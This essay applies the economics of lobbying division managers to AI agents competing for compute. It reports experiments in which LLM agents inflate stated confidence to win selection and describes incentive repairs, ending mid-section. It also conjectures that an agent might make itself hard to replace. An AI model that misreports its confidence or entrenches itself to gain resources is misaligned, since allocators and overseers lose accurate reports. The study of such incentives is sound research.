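# Lobbying division managers and AI agents that compete for resources: where the comparison fails

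## What the theory says about managers who lobby for capital

In a large firm, executives at headquarters usually oversee several divisions, each of which runs one line of business under its own manager. Divisions rarely borrow or sell shares themselves. Headquarters pools the cash they earn, adds what it raises from outside investors, and divides the total among them. Economists call this an internal capital market.

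Unlike a bank, which can do little more than grant or refuse a loan, headquarters controls its divisions' assets, so it can take money from one project and give it to another. This practice has been known as winner-picking since Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1995). Whether headquarters picks well depends on what it knows, and division managers have much of the relevant knowledge. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* reports a 2010 survey of finance chiefs at 115 diversified European companies, in which 71% of those who answered agreed that division managers knew their businesses better than headquarters did.

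The managers who supply the information also have a stake in the decision. A manager may want a larger division for the status or the perks, which are private benefits if the firm's owners do not share them. Managers also have career concerns, because their conduct today affects their later pay, promotion and outside offers. Either motive gives them a reason to lobby. Lobbying, or influence activity, is effort that a competitor for a resource puts into changing the allocator's decision in its own favour. The allocator is whoever divides the resource. A manager can lobby without lying, by looking for evidence on one side only, leaving out an awkward fact, or telling a true story with a slant.

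AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now compete in a similar way. A company might run a dozen agents on one pool of compute, the processor time AI models need to run. Each agent has a task and can ask for more hours. Or an operator might collect many proposals from agents but be able to advance only a fixed number. Some of the agents may be copies, which are instances of one model that run at the same time with the same weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) but different tasks or contexts. The allocator may be a person or another AI model, and it relies partly on what the agents write about their own prospects.

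In both settings the allocator has two kinds of information: manipulable reports, which the competitor can shape, such as forecasts, proposals or stated confidence, and independent records, which the competitor cannot shape, such as measured past output, even if it is noisy.

The theory of lobbying managers is a sensible place to start when studying AI agents that compete for resources, provided that its assumptions are stated explicitly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, advise against carrying the economics of managers over to AI agents wholesale. Evidence on how agents behave is thin, the technology changes quickly, and nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising.

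### How the theory developed

This line of work begins with Milgrom's 1987 working paper *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, published as a journal article in 1988. Milgrom observed that employment contracts usually fail to compensate workers for decisions that managers make after hiring them. If changing jobs is costly, workers who stand to gain or lose from a decision will waste time trying to influence it. His remedy was to give decision makers less discretion, especially where a decision mostly moves benefits between people and otherwise matters little to the organisation. Assigning offices is a plausible example.

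Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, compared three defences against lobbying. An organisation can restrict access to its decision makers, change its criteria to favour people who do well in productive work, or pay people directly to use their time well. They showed that an efficient organisation turns to pay only as a last resort, after adjusting access and criteria.

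Two years later, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used the argument to explain why one giant firm does not produce everything, an old question about firms, in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, a chapter in a volume edited by Alt and Shepsle. Such a firm could in principle leave each unit alone and step in only where that helps. They replied that anyone who has the power to step in gives others a reason to ask them to use it. The resulting influence costs are the effort that people spend on lobbying and on resisting it, plus the loss from worse decisions, including good decisions that an organisation forgoes because of rules it adopts to limit lobbying. These costs arise even when the top executives are honest and competent, unlike the costs of corruption or meddling.

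Milgrom and Roberts (1990) assume that firms ignore or punish lobbyists wherever they can, but they doubt that such a policy is credible in general. Suppose an executive tries to motivate workers by promising the next promotion to the most productive one. When the post falls vacant, another worker has better credentials for it, and the firm gains by breaking the promise. Workers foresee this and polish their credentials instead of working. Executives also need the information that interested parties hold. The US Congress, for example, knows that the armed services have reasons to shade their budget requests. It cannot disentangle rivalry between services, personal ambition and real concern for security, so it ends up deciding on information that it knows to be wrong.

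Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, applied the idea to declining divisions. In a firm with several units, the prospect of layoffs creates influence costs, and a more narrowly focused firm would have fewer or none. This helps explain why firms tend to sell their weak units. The only waste in that model is managers' effort. As Scharfstein and Stein (2000) point out in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, the managers try in vain to stop headquarters from shrinking their divisions, and investment stays efficient.

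Wulf (2009), in *Influence and Inefficiency in the Internal Capital Market*, allowed for bad investment decisions as well as wasted effort. In her model, headquarters receives private signals, which division managers can distort, and public signals, which are noisy but undistorted. Accurate private signals are costly to obtain, so headquarters has to decide how far to rely on each source. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, returned to wasted effort and asked who should hold the right to decide. His model has no headquarters, only two managers who depend on each other's decisions. One may want a marketing campaign to stress durability and the other novelty, and the manager without the right to decide can, for instance, reword the questions for a consumer focus group.

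### A small model of signal jamming

Powell's model is what economists call a signal-jamming model. In such models, someone secretly works to make a report look better, and the allocator expects this and corrects for it. One manager and one allocator are enough to show the logic.

Let s be the true quality of the manager's project, measured against what the allocator expected beforehand, so that its average is zero. Neither side knows s. The manager chooses an amount of lobbying λ in secret, and the allocator then sees a report:

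m = s + λ + noise

The allocator wants to know s. It expects some amount of lobbying, λᵉ, and subtracts it. Because the report is noisy, it then scales down what remains by a weight φ between 0 and 1:

estimate of s = φ(m − λᵉ)

The best weight, φ, is the variance of s divided by the sum of the variances of s and the noise. If the two variances are equal, φ is 0.5.

A higher estimate brings the manager more capital. Say that each unit of the estimate is worth B to the manager, and that lobbying costs kλ²/2. The square stands for a simple fact about time, which Powell stresses: the first hours of lobbying crowd out tasks that hardly matter, and later hours crowd out tasks that do. Since s and the noise both average zero, the manager can expect a payoff of

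Bφ(λ − λᵉ) − kλ²/2

One more unit of lobbying brings in Bφ and costs kλ. The manager stops where the two are equal, which gives

λ* = Bφ/k

With B = 10, φ = 0.5 and k = 5, the manager chooses λ* = 1, and the wasted effort is 5 × 1²/2 = 2.5.

The allocator's expectation λᵉ has no effect on this choice. The allocator can make the same calculation, so it expects lobbying of 1 and subtracts 1, which gives the same estimate as it would have with an honest manager. The capital therefore goes where it would have gone anyway, and effort worth 2.5 is lost.

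The manager keeps lobbying because it is worth the effort whether or not the allocator expects it. If the allocator expects lobbying and subtracts 1, an honest report looks like one from a worse project with the usual lobbying added. The allocator's estimate is then 0.5 too low, so the manager loses 5 and saves only 2.5 in effort. If the allocator is trusting and subtracts nothing, a unit of lobbying gains the manager 5 for an effort of 2.5. A manager who could prove that there had been no lobbying would be 2.5 better off, so the result depends heavily on λ being secret.

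In Powell's version, the formula is λ* = NαΔφ. N is the number of decisions that the manager does not control, α is how much the manager cares about them, and Δ is how far the two managers disagree. NαΔ takes the place of B, and k equals 1. In both versions, a more informative report attracts more lobbying because the allocator relies on it more. If the noise shrinks until φ is 0.8, λ* rises to 1.6 and the waste rises from 2.5 to 6.4.

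The allocator can correct exactly for lobbying only if it knows B and k. If managers differ in how much they want capital and the allocator cannot tell them apart, it will subtract the right amount only on average, and those who want capital most will get too much. Powell also assumes that lobbying shifts the report without making it noisier, which rules out the problem that Congress faces with the military.

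### Seven predictions

Together these papers give seven predictions about competition for capital. Each needs an assumption that may fail for AI agents.

1. Reports lean towards the reporter's own allocation. This follows from λ* being positive, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990) describe employees who distort or withhold what they know. The prediction needs a reporter who gains from a larger allocation and can shape the report. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, 51% of finance chiefs said that the forecasts in investment proposals ran higher than actual outcomes. Overconfidence would produce the same lean, however, so an optimistic forecast is weak evidence of lobbying on its own.

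2. Weak divisions lobby hardest. Meyer and colleagues trace this to the threat of decline and layoffs, which in the small model means a higher B. Scharfstein and Stein reach the same prediction through a lower k, since time away from productive work costs a weak division less. The assumption is therefore either that losing the contest hurts the weak more, or that lobbying uses up time that the strong could spend better.

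3. Capital tilts towards weak divisions. Signal jamming alone does not produce this, because the allocator corrects for the lobbying. The source is Scharfstein and Stein, who need a chief executive with interests of her own, for whom it is cheaper to placate a manager with the firm's capital than with cash. Nearly half of the finance chiefs in the European survey (47%) said that they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. Of those, only 13% rated the retention of division managers as an important reason, so the even spread is better documented than this explanation of it.

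4. The allocator discounts manipulable reports and relies more on independent records. This goes further than subtracting the expected lobbying. The allocator gives the report less weight than accuracy alone would justify, in order to make lobbying less worthwhile. Take the numbers above, set both variances to 1, and let each unit of squared error in the estimate cost the firm 20. At a weight of 0.5, errors cost 10 on average and lobbying costs 2.5. At a weight of 0.4, errors cost 10.4 but lobbying only 1.6, and the total falls from 12.5 to 12. Wulf finds a discount of this sort where managers hold shares in the firm and so pay a high private price for distortion. Headquarters may then commit itself to put too little weight on their signals and too much on public ones such as Tobin's Q, the market value of a business relative to the cost of replacing its assets. An independent record has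 to exist for this, and the allocator has to be able to bind itself, since once the report is in, a weight of 0.5 looks better again.

5. The allocator gains by limiting its own discretion or closing channels. Milgrom argued for less discretion and Milgrom and Roberts (1988) for less access. In Powell's closed-door policy the decision maker receives no report, so nobody has anything to lobby over. Executives can get close to this by overfilling their diaries, by moving away from the people who want their attention, or by deciding before the information arrives. The price is ignorance. With the numbers from prediction 4, the report saves the firm 10 in errors and brings 2.5 of lobbying, so the door should stay open; closing it would pay only if a unit of squared error cost less than 5.

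The prediction has some experimental support. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) set up small laboratory firms in which three employees worked for one manager and could, in some sessions, spend time making their output look higher to that manager. Where the manager set pay freely, this option lowered the firm's production. Equal pay, which leaves the manager no discretion, did better than free choice when lobbying was possible and worse when it was not. Some employees lobbied even under equal pay, when they had no money to gain from it, perhaps because they cared how they ranked. The prediction requires that the allocator can refuse to listen to lobbying and that lobbying carries little useful information. Laux disputes the second condition, arguing that some influence cost can improve the allocation of capital because it affects how much managers find out.

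6. Rewarding managers for the whole firm's results reduces lobbying. Finance chiefs believe in this more than theorists do. In the European survey 73% rated firm-wide performance pay as very or highly important for truthful forecasts, the top score among nine practices, while Milgrom and Roberts (1988) put financial incentives last. The small model suggests one reason for caution. Since the allocator has already corrected for the expected lobbying, a little more or less of it barely changes the quality of the decision, and a manager with a share in the firm hardly feels the difference. Firm-wide pay has to work by replacing divisional rewards, which lowers B, or by making managers bear more of the cost of wasted time, which raises k. Either way, the competitor has to care about the reward, and care enough to offset the private benefits of a larger division.

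7. Separating units can be worth its cost. Meyer and colleagues explain divestment in this way, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990) add universities that make each school live on its own revenue. Their main case is the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year it had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff, while a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. They put the failure down to excessive intervention, partly under pressure from other divisions, which is a reasonable reading of a single case.

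In Powell's arithmetic, if one manager controls two decisions, the other has twice as much to lobby for and, with the numbers above, chooses λ = 2 at a cost of 10. If each manager controls one decision, both choose λ = 1, at a total cost of 5. The saving depends on lobbying costs rising faster than the amount of lobbying, and on a boundary that actually removes the power to shift resources across it. The saving must be weighed against the loss from giving a decision to the manager who cares less about it.

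### Five suspected differences

AI agents may depart from these assumptions in five ways. An agent can write a more persuasive proposal in seconds, so k, which stands for hours that a manager could have spent on other work, may be close to zero. Competitors may be copies of one model, which Hadfield and Koh expect to make correlated mistakes, and it is unclear whether one copy treats another's gain as its own loss. Agents can leave logs of what they wrote and did, so an operator may be able to observe some of the lobbying that the theory assumes is secret. The allocator may also be an AI model, and it may not expect lobbying or correct for it as the allocator in the small model does. Finally, an agent may have no career and no private benefits. B would then be zero, and the theory would predict no lobbying unless training has given the agent some other motive.

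## Division managers in real firms: time, careers and private benefits

Scharfstein and Stein's model explains why managers of weak divisions lobby most and why their firms give them too much capital. It has a separate term for each human factor, so one can remove a factor and see which results still hold. The signal-jamming model is less suited to this because its B combines every motive.

### Why strong divisions subsidise weak ones

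A firm has two divisions, one more productive than the other, and operates for two periods. In the first, each manager has h hours and splits them between productive work, e, and lobbying, r:

e + r = h

A manager who works more produces more output and enjoys a small share of it as a private benefit. In the second period, the chief executive divides a fixed sum of new capital between the divisions. By then both managers know their divisions so well that output would drop if they left, so the chief executive wants to keep them.

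The managers lobby by polishing their résumés. They attend industry conventions and accept needless speaking engagements, which raises what another employer would offer them. This outside option is g(r), and a manager stays only if

cash wage + private benefit from the division ≥ g(r)

This condition is the retention constraint. Lobbying here works through a threat to leave, whereas in the signal-jamming model it works by persuasion.

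Suppose lobbying would bring either manager a gain of 1.5 in the second period. The manager of the strong division, where an hour of work produces more, would have to give up private benefits of 2 and so does not lobby. The manager of the weak division would give up only 1 and so does lobby.

The weak division's manager usually also gains more from lobbying. Suppose private benefits are 5% of output and that, with capital divided efficiently, the weak division would produce 100 and the strong one 400. The managers would get 5 and 20 by staying. If lobbying raises the outside option to 6.5, the weak division's manager can credibly threaten to leave, and the chief executive has to provide another 1.5. The strong division's manager would stay anyway, so the outside option gives that manager no bargaining power. Scharfstein and Stein call this the satisfaction effect.

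The chief executive could pay the 1.5 in cash. Outside investors would prefer that, but they cannot contract with division managers directly or dictate how she splits the capital. She is only their agent, and in the basic model she can spend any cash she saves on herself, for instance on travel. She would also have a reason to save cash if she wanted to report higher earnings before selling some of her shares. She cannot keep capital for herself in this way, because she has to put it into one division or the other.

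Suppose she also enjoys 5% of output, and that output rises with the square root of capital. She can give the weak division's manager the missing 1.5 by moving enough capital to raise that division's output from 100 to 130. This lowers the strong division's output from 400 to about 364. The firm loses about 6 in total, but she loses only 0.3, much less than she would lose by paying the manager 1.5 in cash. The strong division's manager still gets about 18 and has no reason to leave.

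However much the chief executive favors the weak division, the last unit of capital in the strong division earns at most 1 + (manager's share ÷ chief executive's share) times what it earns in the weak one, or twice as much if their shares are equal. If she bore the whole loss, as an owner would, the ratio could not exceed 1.05. Most of the potential misallocation therefore comes from her small stake in the firm's output, and lobbying only determines which division gets too much capital.

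The subsidy also arises only when one division is much stronger than the other. If both are weak, both managers lobby, but taking capital from either would only increase what the chief executive owes that manager, so she pays both in cash and divides the capital efficiently. If both are of middling strength, the outcome can depend on what each manager expects the other to do. Each may lobby only out of fear that the other will lobby and take capital away, even though both would be better off if neither did.

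### Removing the human ingredients

If lobbying takes no time from work and the gain is 1.5 for both managers, both lobby. The chief executive then has to compensate both, and the subsidy disappears, as it does with two weak divisions. But in the version with an outside option of 6.5, the strong division's manager has no reason to lobby even when lobbying takes no time. Only the weak division's manager lobbies, and capital is still skewed towards that division.

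When lobbying takes no time or effort, whether weak competitors lobby hardest therefore depends on how they lobby. The satisfaction effect applies to lobbying by threat, since a manager who is happy to stay cannot threaten to leave. A competitor who lobbies by persuasion can gain from a better-looking report however much it already has. AI agents that write proposals are closer to this second case, so once lobbying takes them no time or effort, there is little reason to expect the weak ones to lobby more.

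Setting g(r) to zero removes the outside option. No manager can then credibly threaten to leave, so the chief executive has no reason to offer anyone extra, and managers gain nothing by polishing their résumés. Nobody lobbies, and capital goes where it earns the most. An AI agent with no other possible employer is in this position, so the basic model gives no reason to expect it to lobby.

If the model drops the private benefit but keeps the outside option, managers lose nothing by neglecting their divisions, so both spend all their time on lobbying. But extra capital cannot retain a manager who gains nothing from running a larger division, so the chief executive has to pay in cash and divides the capital efficiently. The model exaggerates the increase in lobbying, because private benefits are its managers' only reason to work, and a real firm could tie their pay to results. The efficient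 division of capital is a more robust result, because an allocator can compensate a competitor with a resource only if the competitor values the resource itself.

Scharfstein and Stein also describe a "scorched earth" variant, in which the manager spends time making the job harder for a successor, for instance by keeping opaque accounts or hiding information. The manager's outside option stays at zero, and their leverage comes from the output the firm would lose by replacing them. This leverage is useful only to a manager with some bargaining power. If the chief executive can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a manager with no alternative, she need not share any of the savings from keeping that manager.

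This version seems the most likely to have an AI counterpart, because it needs neither a salary nor a rival employer. A coding agent might leave a project in a state that only makes sense with the context it has built up. Its operator might then give it more compute to finish, rather than pay for a fresh agent to work everything out again. A copy would have the same weights, so the incumbent's advantage would have to lie in its notes, files and memory, and the operator could remove much of that advantage by requiring a readable handover. The agent could also become hard to replace without trying to. It would be lobbying only if the prospect of continuing, or of getting more compute, had shaped how it worked. So far this is a conjecture from the model of division managers.

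### What the evidence can separate

There is reasonable evidence that conglomerates tilt capital towards weak divisions, and some evidence that the chief executive's incentives matter. Scharfstein and Stein cite an earlier study by Scharfstein, who found that investment in conglomerates follows opportunities more closely where top managers own more of the firm. Chevalier objected that this line of research compares conglomerates' divisions with independent companies that may differ from them. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein avoided this problem by following the same divisions before and after they left a conglomerate. They found that a division's investment responded markedly less to opportunities while it was part of the conglomerate. This evidence does not show that lobbying causes the tilt towards weak divisions.

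Lobbying is hard to observe, so economists usually measure which managers have power or connections and then look at who gets capital. A well-connected manager may get more capital either through pressure or favours, or because headquarters has better information about that manager's division.

The most direct evidence is a survey in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, in which 56% of finance chiefs agreed that division managers try to influence headquarters' capital allocation and 14% disagreed. Agreement was 68% among those who said that managers prefer running large divisions and 40% among the rest, which fits private benefits as a motive. Only 11% thought that managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies, so the complaint is about how managers use their effort, not how hard they work.

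Only about a third of these finance chiefs consider their divisions' forecasts relatively reliable. To keep forecasts truthful, 69% put high importance on proposals with information that headquarters can verify, and 53% put high importance on setting the hurdle rate, the minimum forecast return a project needs for approval, above the true cost of capital. Raising the hurdle rate is a crude version of the correction in the signal-jamming model. It marks every proposal down for expected exaggeration, which penalises managers who do not exaggerate.

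Only 115 of the 992 firms approached answered the European survey, and because the replies were anonymous, nobody can check them against the firms' accounts. A finance chief may also struggle to tell lobbying from honest enthusiasm.

McNeil and Smythe (2009), in *Division Manager Lobbying Power and the Allocation of Capital*, measured lobbying power by a manager's tenure, time in the position, seat on the board and status as a top executive. Managers with more lobbying power than their colleagues had an advantage in competing for capital. Owning shares in the firm seemed to restrain them, which supports the prediction that a stake in the whole firm reduces lobbying. These measures cannot rule out that long-serving managers are also more capable or better understood at headquarters. But firms with larger disparities in lobbying power had lower excess value, which compares a diversified firm's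 value with that of single-business firms in the same industries. This counts somewhat against the view that powerful managers merely supply better information, though badly run firms may also be more likely to let such disparities grow.

Personal connections are a different measure of influence. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, collected data on 1,105 managers of 888 divisions at 224 large American firms between 2000 and 2008. They counted a manager as connected to the chief executive if the two had attended the same university, worked together elsewhere or belonged to the same nonprofit organisation. Connected managers received 9.2% more capital, or about $5.3 million a year, according to Duchin and Sosyura's (2012) summary of the version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013. Formal influence, such as board membership and seniority,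 had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with McNeil and Smythe's results.

Connected managers might get more capital because they are better at their jobs. To account for this, Duchin and Sosyura looked at changes of chief executive in which a manager stayed in the same division but gained or lost a connection. Divisions received more capital when their manager gained a connection and less when the manager lost one. This effect was about twice as large as the effect of appointing connected managers to capital-rich divisions.

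The test rules out fixed differences in ability, but a new connection could still improve the flow of information. Connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower firm value in firms with weak governance, as one would expect from favouritism, but with better investment and higher value in firms with high information asymmetry. However, the measures of asymmetry came from stock analysts' forecasts, so they reflect what outsiders know about the firm, which may be quite different from what headquarters knows about its divisions.

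Connections between division managers may be more benign. Jandik and Salikhova (2025) found in *Social Connections and Capital Allocation in Multidivisional Firms* that investment followed growth opportunities more closely in divisions whose managers were better connected to their peers.

Cremers, Huang and Sautner (2009) ran a sharper test in *Internal Capital Markets and Corporate Politics in a Banking Group*, using 181 local banks that jointly own their headquarters and get outside funding only through it. Each bank has between one and ten votes, allocated decades earlier and only loosely tied to its ownership share. They measured a bank's influence as its share of the votes divided by its share of the ownership. When influence was one standard deviation higher, the ratio of net funding from headquarters to the bank's assets was higher by about a third of the median ratio.

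Both explanations predict this, and both predict that an influential bank will keep lending when it loses deposits. Their predictions differ when deposits flow in. A manager who wants a larger bank would use influence to keep the cash and lend more. A bank that can explain its needs to headquarters has no reason to expand just because deposits have grown. Cremers and colleagues found that after an inflow, influential banks increased their lending less than other banks did. The difference was greater for banks far from headquarters and for business loans, where information is harder to pass on.

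This study separates lobbying from information better than the others do, and its results favour information as the explanation. However, it covers only one banking group, and a vote is not the same as effort spent on lobbying.

Evidence from another single organisation suggests the opposite. *Looking Inside a Conglomerate* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2009) uses internal accounts from a European firm with five divisions and 22 business units. It classes division heads as powerful if they had long tenure, local nationality or an engineering degree, since engineers had always run the firm. Power had no effect on planned budgets, which went through a formal procedure. But the firm had unplanned cash to distribute on eight occasions, when it sold stakes in other companies. In those quarters, the average unit's investment rose by 53%, and units under powerful division heads gained significantly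 more.

Power did not predict better performance in that version of the study. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that powerful managers overinvested after windfalls and that their units then performed worse. Better information does not easily explain this result. The contrast between planned budgets and sudden windfalls also supports the prediction that allocators gain by limiting their own discretion, although the two differ in other ways.

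### When lobbying helps the firm

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, argues that a firm may want to require lobbying, which the work discussed so far treats as at best a side effect of useful communication. In his model, headquarters approves a project only if the division manager puts a set amount of effort into arguing for it, through meetings, presentations and financial analyses. The effort need not produce anything. The manager can find out whether the project is good, but doing so is a personal burden. The manager gets a private benefit from any approved project, and a larger one if the project is good.

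Suppose half of all projects are good, and approval is worth 4 to the manager if the project is good and 1 if it is bad. If asking takes no effort, the manager always asks and has no reason to find out whether the project is good. Now suppose headquarters requires work that the manager would give up 2.5 to avoid. A manager who asks without knowing gets 2.5 on average from approval and so breaks even. A manager who knows asks only for good projects and gains 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.75 to the manager, and headquarters can infer from the request that the project is good.

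The firm has to choose the requirement carefully, because at a cost of 1.5 or 3.5, learning the project's quality would be worth only 0.25 to the manager. When projects vary over a range of quality, the requirement that best motivates research usually doesn't admit exactly the profitable projects, so a firm that uses it has to forgo some good investments or accept some bad ones.

Laux shows that the argument holds without private benefits if the firm pays wages that depend on the project's outcome. Such a firm might otherwise have to reward managers for proposing nothing, to stop them from proposing projects blindly. Making proposals laborious also discourages blind proposals and costs the firm less.

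Two assumptions matter for AI agents. The first is that headquarters can see how much effort the manager makes, whereas in the signal-jamming model lobbying is secret. The second is that the manager finds the effort burdensome. Laux cites a study of twelve large companies in which division managers could get more capital by making a good case, but only with a major effort. If an agent can produce an equally elaborate case in seconds, the operator learns nothing about the project from the fact that it did so. To get the same effect, the operator would have to make the agent give up something it would rather keep, perhaps part of its existing compute, with each request.

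### Careers as a motive and a restraint

Division managers have strong career reasons to build a relationship with the chief executive. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Hadlock, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed division managers at large American firms from 2000 to 2015, using 5,986 yearly observations. Managers with a connection to the chief executive were about 40% less likely to leave in circumstances that suggested they were forced out, and about 75% more likely to be promoted. Poor results put managers' jobs at risk only if they had no such connection.

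A chief executive might protect a connected manager because she knows that the division's bad results are temporary. Hadlock and colleagues looked for recoveries in the divisions of protected managers and found none; if anything, those divisions improved less. They conclude, with some caution, that favouritism explains more of the protection on average than better information does. They also see signs that connections give the chief executive useful information about divisions far from the firm's main business, which she is likely to understand less well.

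But managers also put their careers at risk when they inflate a forecast, because headquarters may catch them and fire them. Hadlock and colleagues find that managers who leave without a new job lined up tend to have poor prospects afterwards. Some of them were probably weaker managers to begin with, but the finding still suggests that many division managers have a less valuable outside option than the résumé-polishing story requires, and more reason to be careful.

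A manager's reputation also affects the next budget. In the European survey, 79% of finance chiefs gave high importance to their assessment of a manager's ability to deliver the expected results. That gives managers a reason to impress headquarters and to avoid promising returns they can't deliver. Perhaps for this reason, managers seem to be selective about what they propose. The median is five proposals per division a year, and firms approve 78% of proposals on average. Managers may also submit few proposals because headquarters has little time to read them.

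The restraint works only if someone compares forecasts with outcomes. Only 44% of the finance chiefs rated audits after an investment as highly important for keeping forecasts truthful, and even a careful audit may not distinguish a biased forecast from bad luck. Connected managers seem both to get more capital and to keep their jobs when results are poor.

An AI agent without a career would lack this restraint. If training still gives it a reason to seek resources, it may have a motive to lobby and nothing to lose if it is caught.

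## Six agents that compete for two places by stating their confidence

An experimenter can announce a payoff to AI agents and then change it while keeping the model, the task and the evidence the same. This is close to switching a division manager's private benefits on and off to see how the forecasts change, which nobody can do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents lobby by stating a single number. Six agents each hold a candidate answer and state their confidence in it. A coordinator, which acts as the allocator, selects the two agents with the highest stated confidence.

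### What happened when selection paid

The tasks were 200 queries from AgentWebBench, a test in which agents look for relevant documents on the web. Two agents ran on the language model Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first found documents and estimated the probability that they were relevant. Zhou and colleagues then froze the documents, the supporting evidence and this estimate, which they treat as the agent's belief, so the agent could change only what it reported.

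The same model stated its confidence again under three conditions, with 1,200 reports in each. The first was neutral and offered no payoff, the second announced a benefit for being selected, and the third added a score for accuracy. The neutral condition is a control, because a language model may give a different number when asked twice. In that condition, the second answer differed from the frozen belief by 0.185 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing reports only with the frozen beliefs would have counted much of this variation as lobbying.

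Rewarding agents for being selected raised their stated confidence by 0.218 relative to the neutral reports (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the eligible agents, those whose frozen beliefs left them outside the top two, 95.8% reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff, compared with none in the neutral condition. The accuracy score reduced the shift to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

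Unlike the allocator in the signal-jamming model, this coordinator takes reports at face value. A better one might learn a separate correction for each agent from past outcomes, as *MARGIN* (2026) proposes, though that method assumes agents do not change how they report in response. The coordinator would still lose some information, because confidence cannot exceed 1. If agents with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.8 both report 0.95, the coordinator cannot tell them apart by subtracting a correction.

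Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured a loss of this kind. They put mathematics questions to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, once plainly and once within a game that rewarded it whenever a user delegated a task to it. The model's average confidence was 0.285 higher when it was right than when it was wrong in the plain answers, but only 0.139 higher in the game. For a simpler version of the game, they calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model reported would still suffer about 71% of that loss. Powell's assumption that lobbying shifts a report without making it noisier therefore looks doubtful for AI agents.

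### Why a small exaggeration always pays

The accuracy score in the experiment is a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported confidence, and y is 1 if the documents turn out to be relevant and 0 if they do not. An agent with belief q expects to lose

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The agent can do nothing about the first term on the right. The second is zero if it reports its belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. An agent that exaggerates by d loses d², or ηd² if the operator multiplies the score by a weight η. If the exaggeration wins a place worth b, it pays whenever

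b > ηd²

An agent with a belief of 0.60 can take the second place from a rival at 0.64 by reporting 0.65, which makes d 0.05. In the experiment, selection was worth 1 and η was 1, so the agent's expected loss would be 0.0025 and its gain 400 times that. The operator could deter it by raising η above 400, but deterring an agent that needed to exaggerate by only 0.01 would require an η above 10,000. No finite η is enough for every case, because an agent gets the full benefit as soon as it passes the cutoff, while the expected loss shrinks with the square of the exaggeration.

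The term ηd² plays the same role as kλ²/2 in the signal-jamming model. Stating a higher number takes an agent no time, so the operator has to impose a penalty for exaggerating. The benefit differs from that model, however, because here an agent gains only by passing a cutoff. If the coordinator instead divided its attention smoothly, so that each unit of reported confidence brought a benefit of B, every agent would exaggerate by B/(2η) and the coordinator could subtract that amount (as long as no agent reached the ceiling of 1). With a cutoff, the useful exaggeration depends on how far each agent's belief lies below it, which the coordinator does not know.

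This also changes who lobbies. With a benefit of 0.04 and a weight of 1, only agents within 0.2 of the cutoff gain by exaggerating, so the weakest don't lobby. With the experiment's benefit of 1, every agent gains by exaggerating, and those with the lowest beliefs have to exaggerate most.

Agents with accurate beliefs can still gain by misreporting them. Zhou and colleagues also ran replays in which a program chose the report that maximized each agent's reward. Under the accuracy score, the DeepSeek agents' reports were on average 0.67 away from their beliefs, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen agents, even though the DeepSeek agents' beliefs were by far the most accurate. Presumably the DeepSeek agents had realistic, low estimates and overconfident rivals had set a high cutoff. The quality of the selected documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.453 with honest reports, 0.328 with the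 accuracy score and 0.274 when agents were rewarded only for being selected.

By this arithmetic, every eligible agent in the original experiment should have crossed the cutoff even with the accuracy score in place. Only about half did, so the language models exaggerated less than was in their interest. They may have failed to do the calculation, or they may have read the mention of accuracy as a request for honesty. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed. These agents could also see their rivals' reports, so the tool may not account for the whole increase, but better arithmetic seems to have made them less honest.

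### Two ways to make honesty pay

The simpler repair is to cancel the benefit of selection. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked it out for experts who care what the decision maker does with their forecasts. One of his examples is an employee who misreports demand for a product so that research money goes to her own division. The decision maker promises to deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision and then pays a proper score:

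payoff = benefit − deduction + score

If the deduction equals the benefit, only the score affects an agent's payoff, so it does best to report honestly. The agent that reported 0.65 would gain 1 from winning a place, lose 1 to the deduction and end up 0.0025 worse off. Boutilier points out that the expert does not need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as she can check afterwards which decision was taken.

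The other repair adds a charge for the loss an agent imposes on others. The idea comes from auction theory. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, which is what the item was worth to the runner-up. Zhou and colleagues keep the deduction and the score. They also credit a selected agent for documents that prove relevant, and charge it for the value the displaced agent would have added, as estimated from the displaced agent's report.

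In the experiment the second place has a weight of 0.63, because documents placed lower count for less. The agent with a belief of 0.60 can expect a credit of 0.63 × 0.60 if it gets in, but it is charged 0.63 × 0.64 for displacing its rival, so it loses about 0.025. That is ten times as much as it loses through the score. The score is still necessary, because the charge only discourages reports that change the selection. In one case without the score, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 and do equally well.

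Zhou and colleagues tried both repairs with the agents that had the payoff tool:

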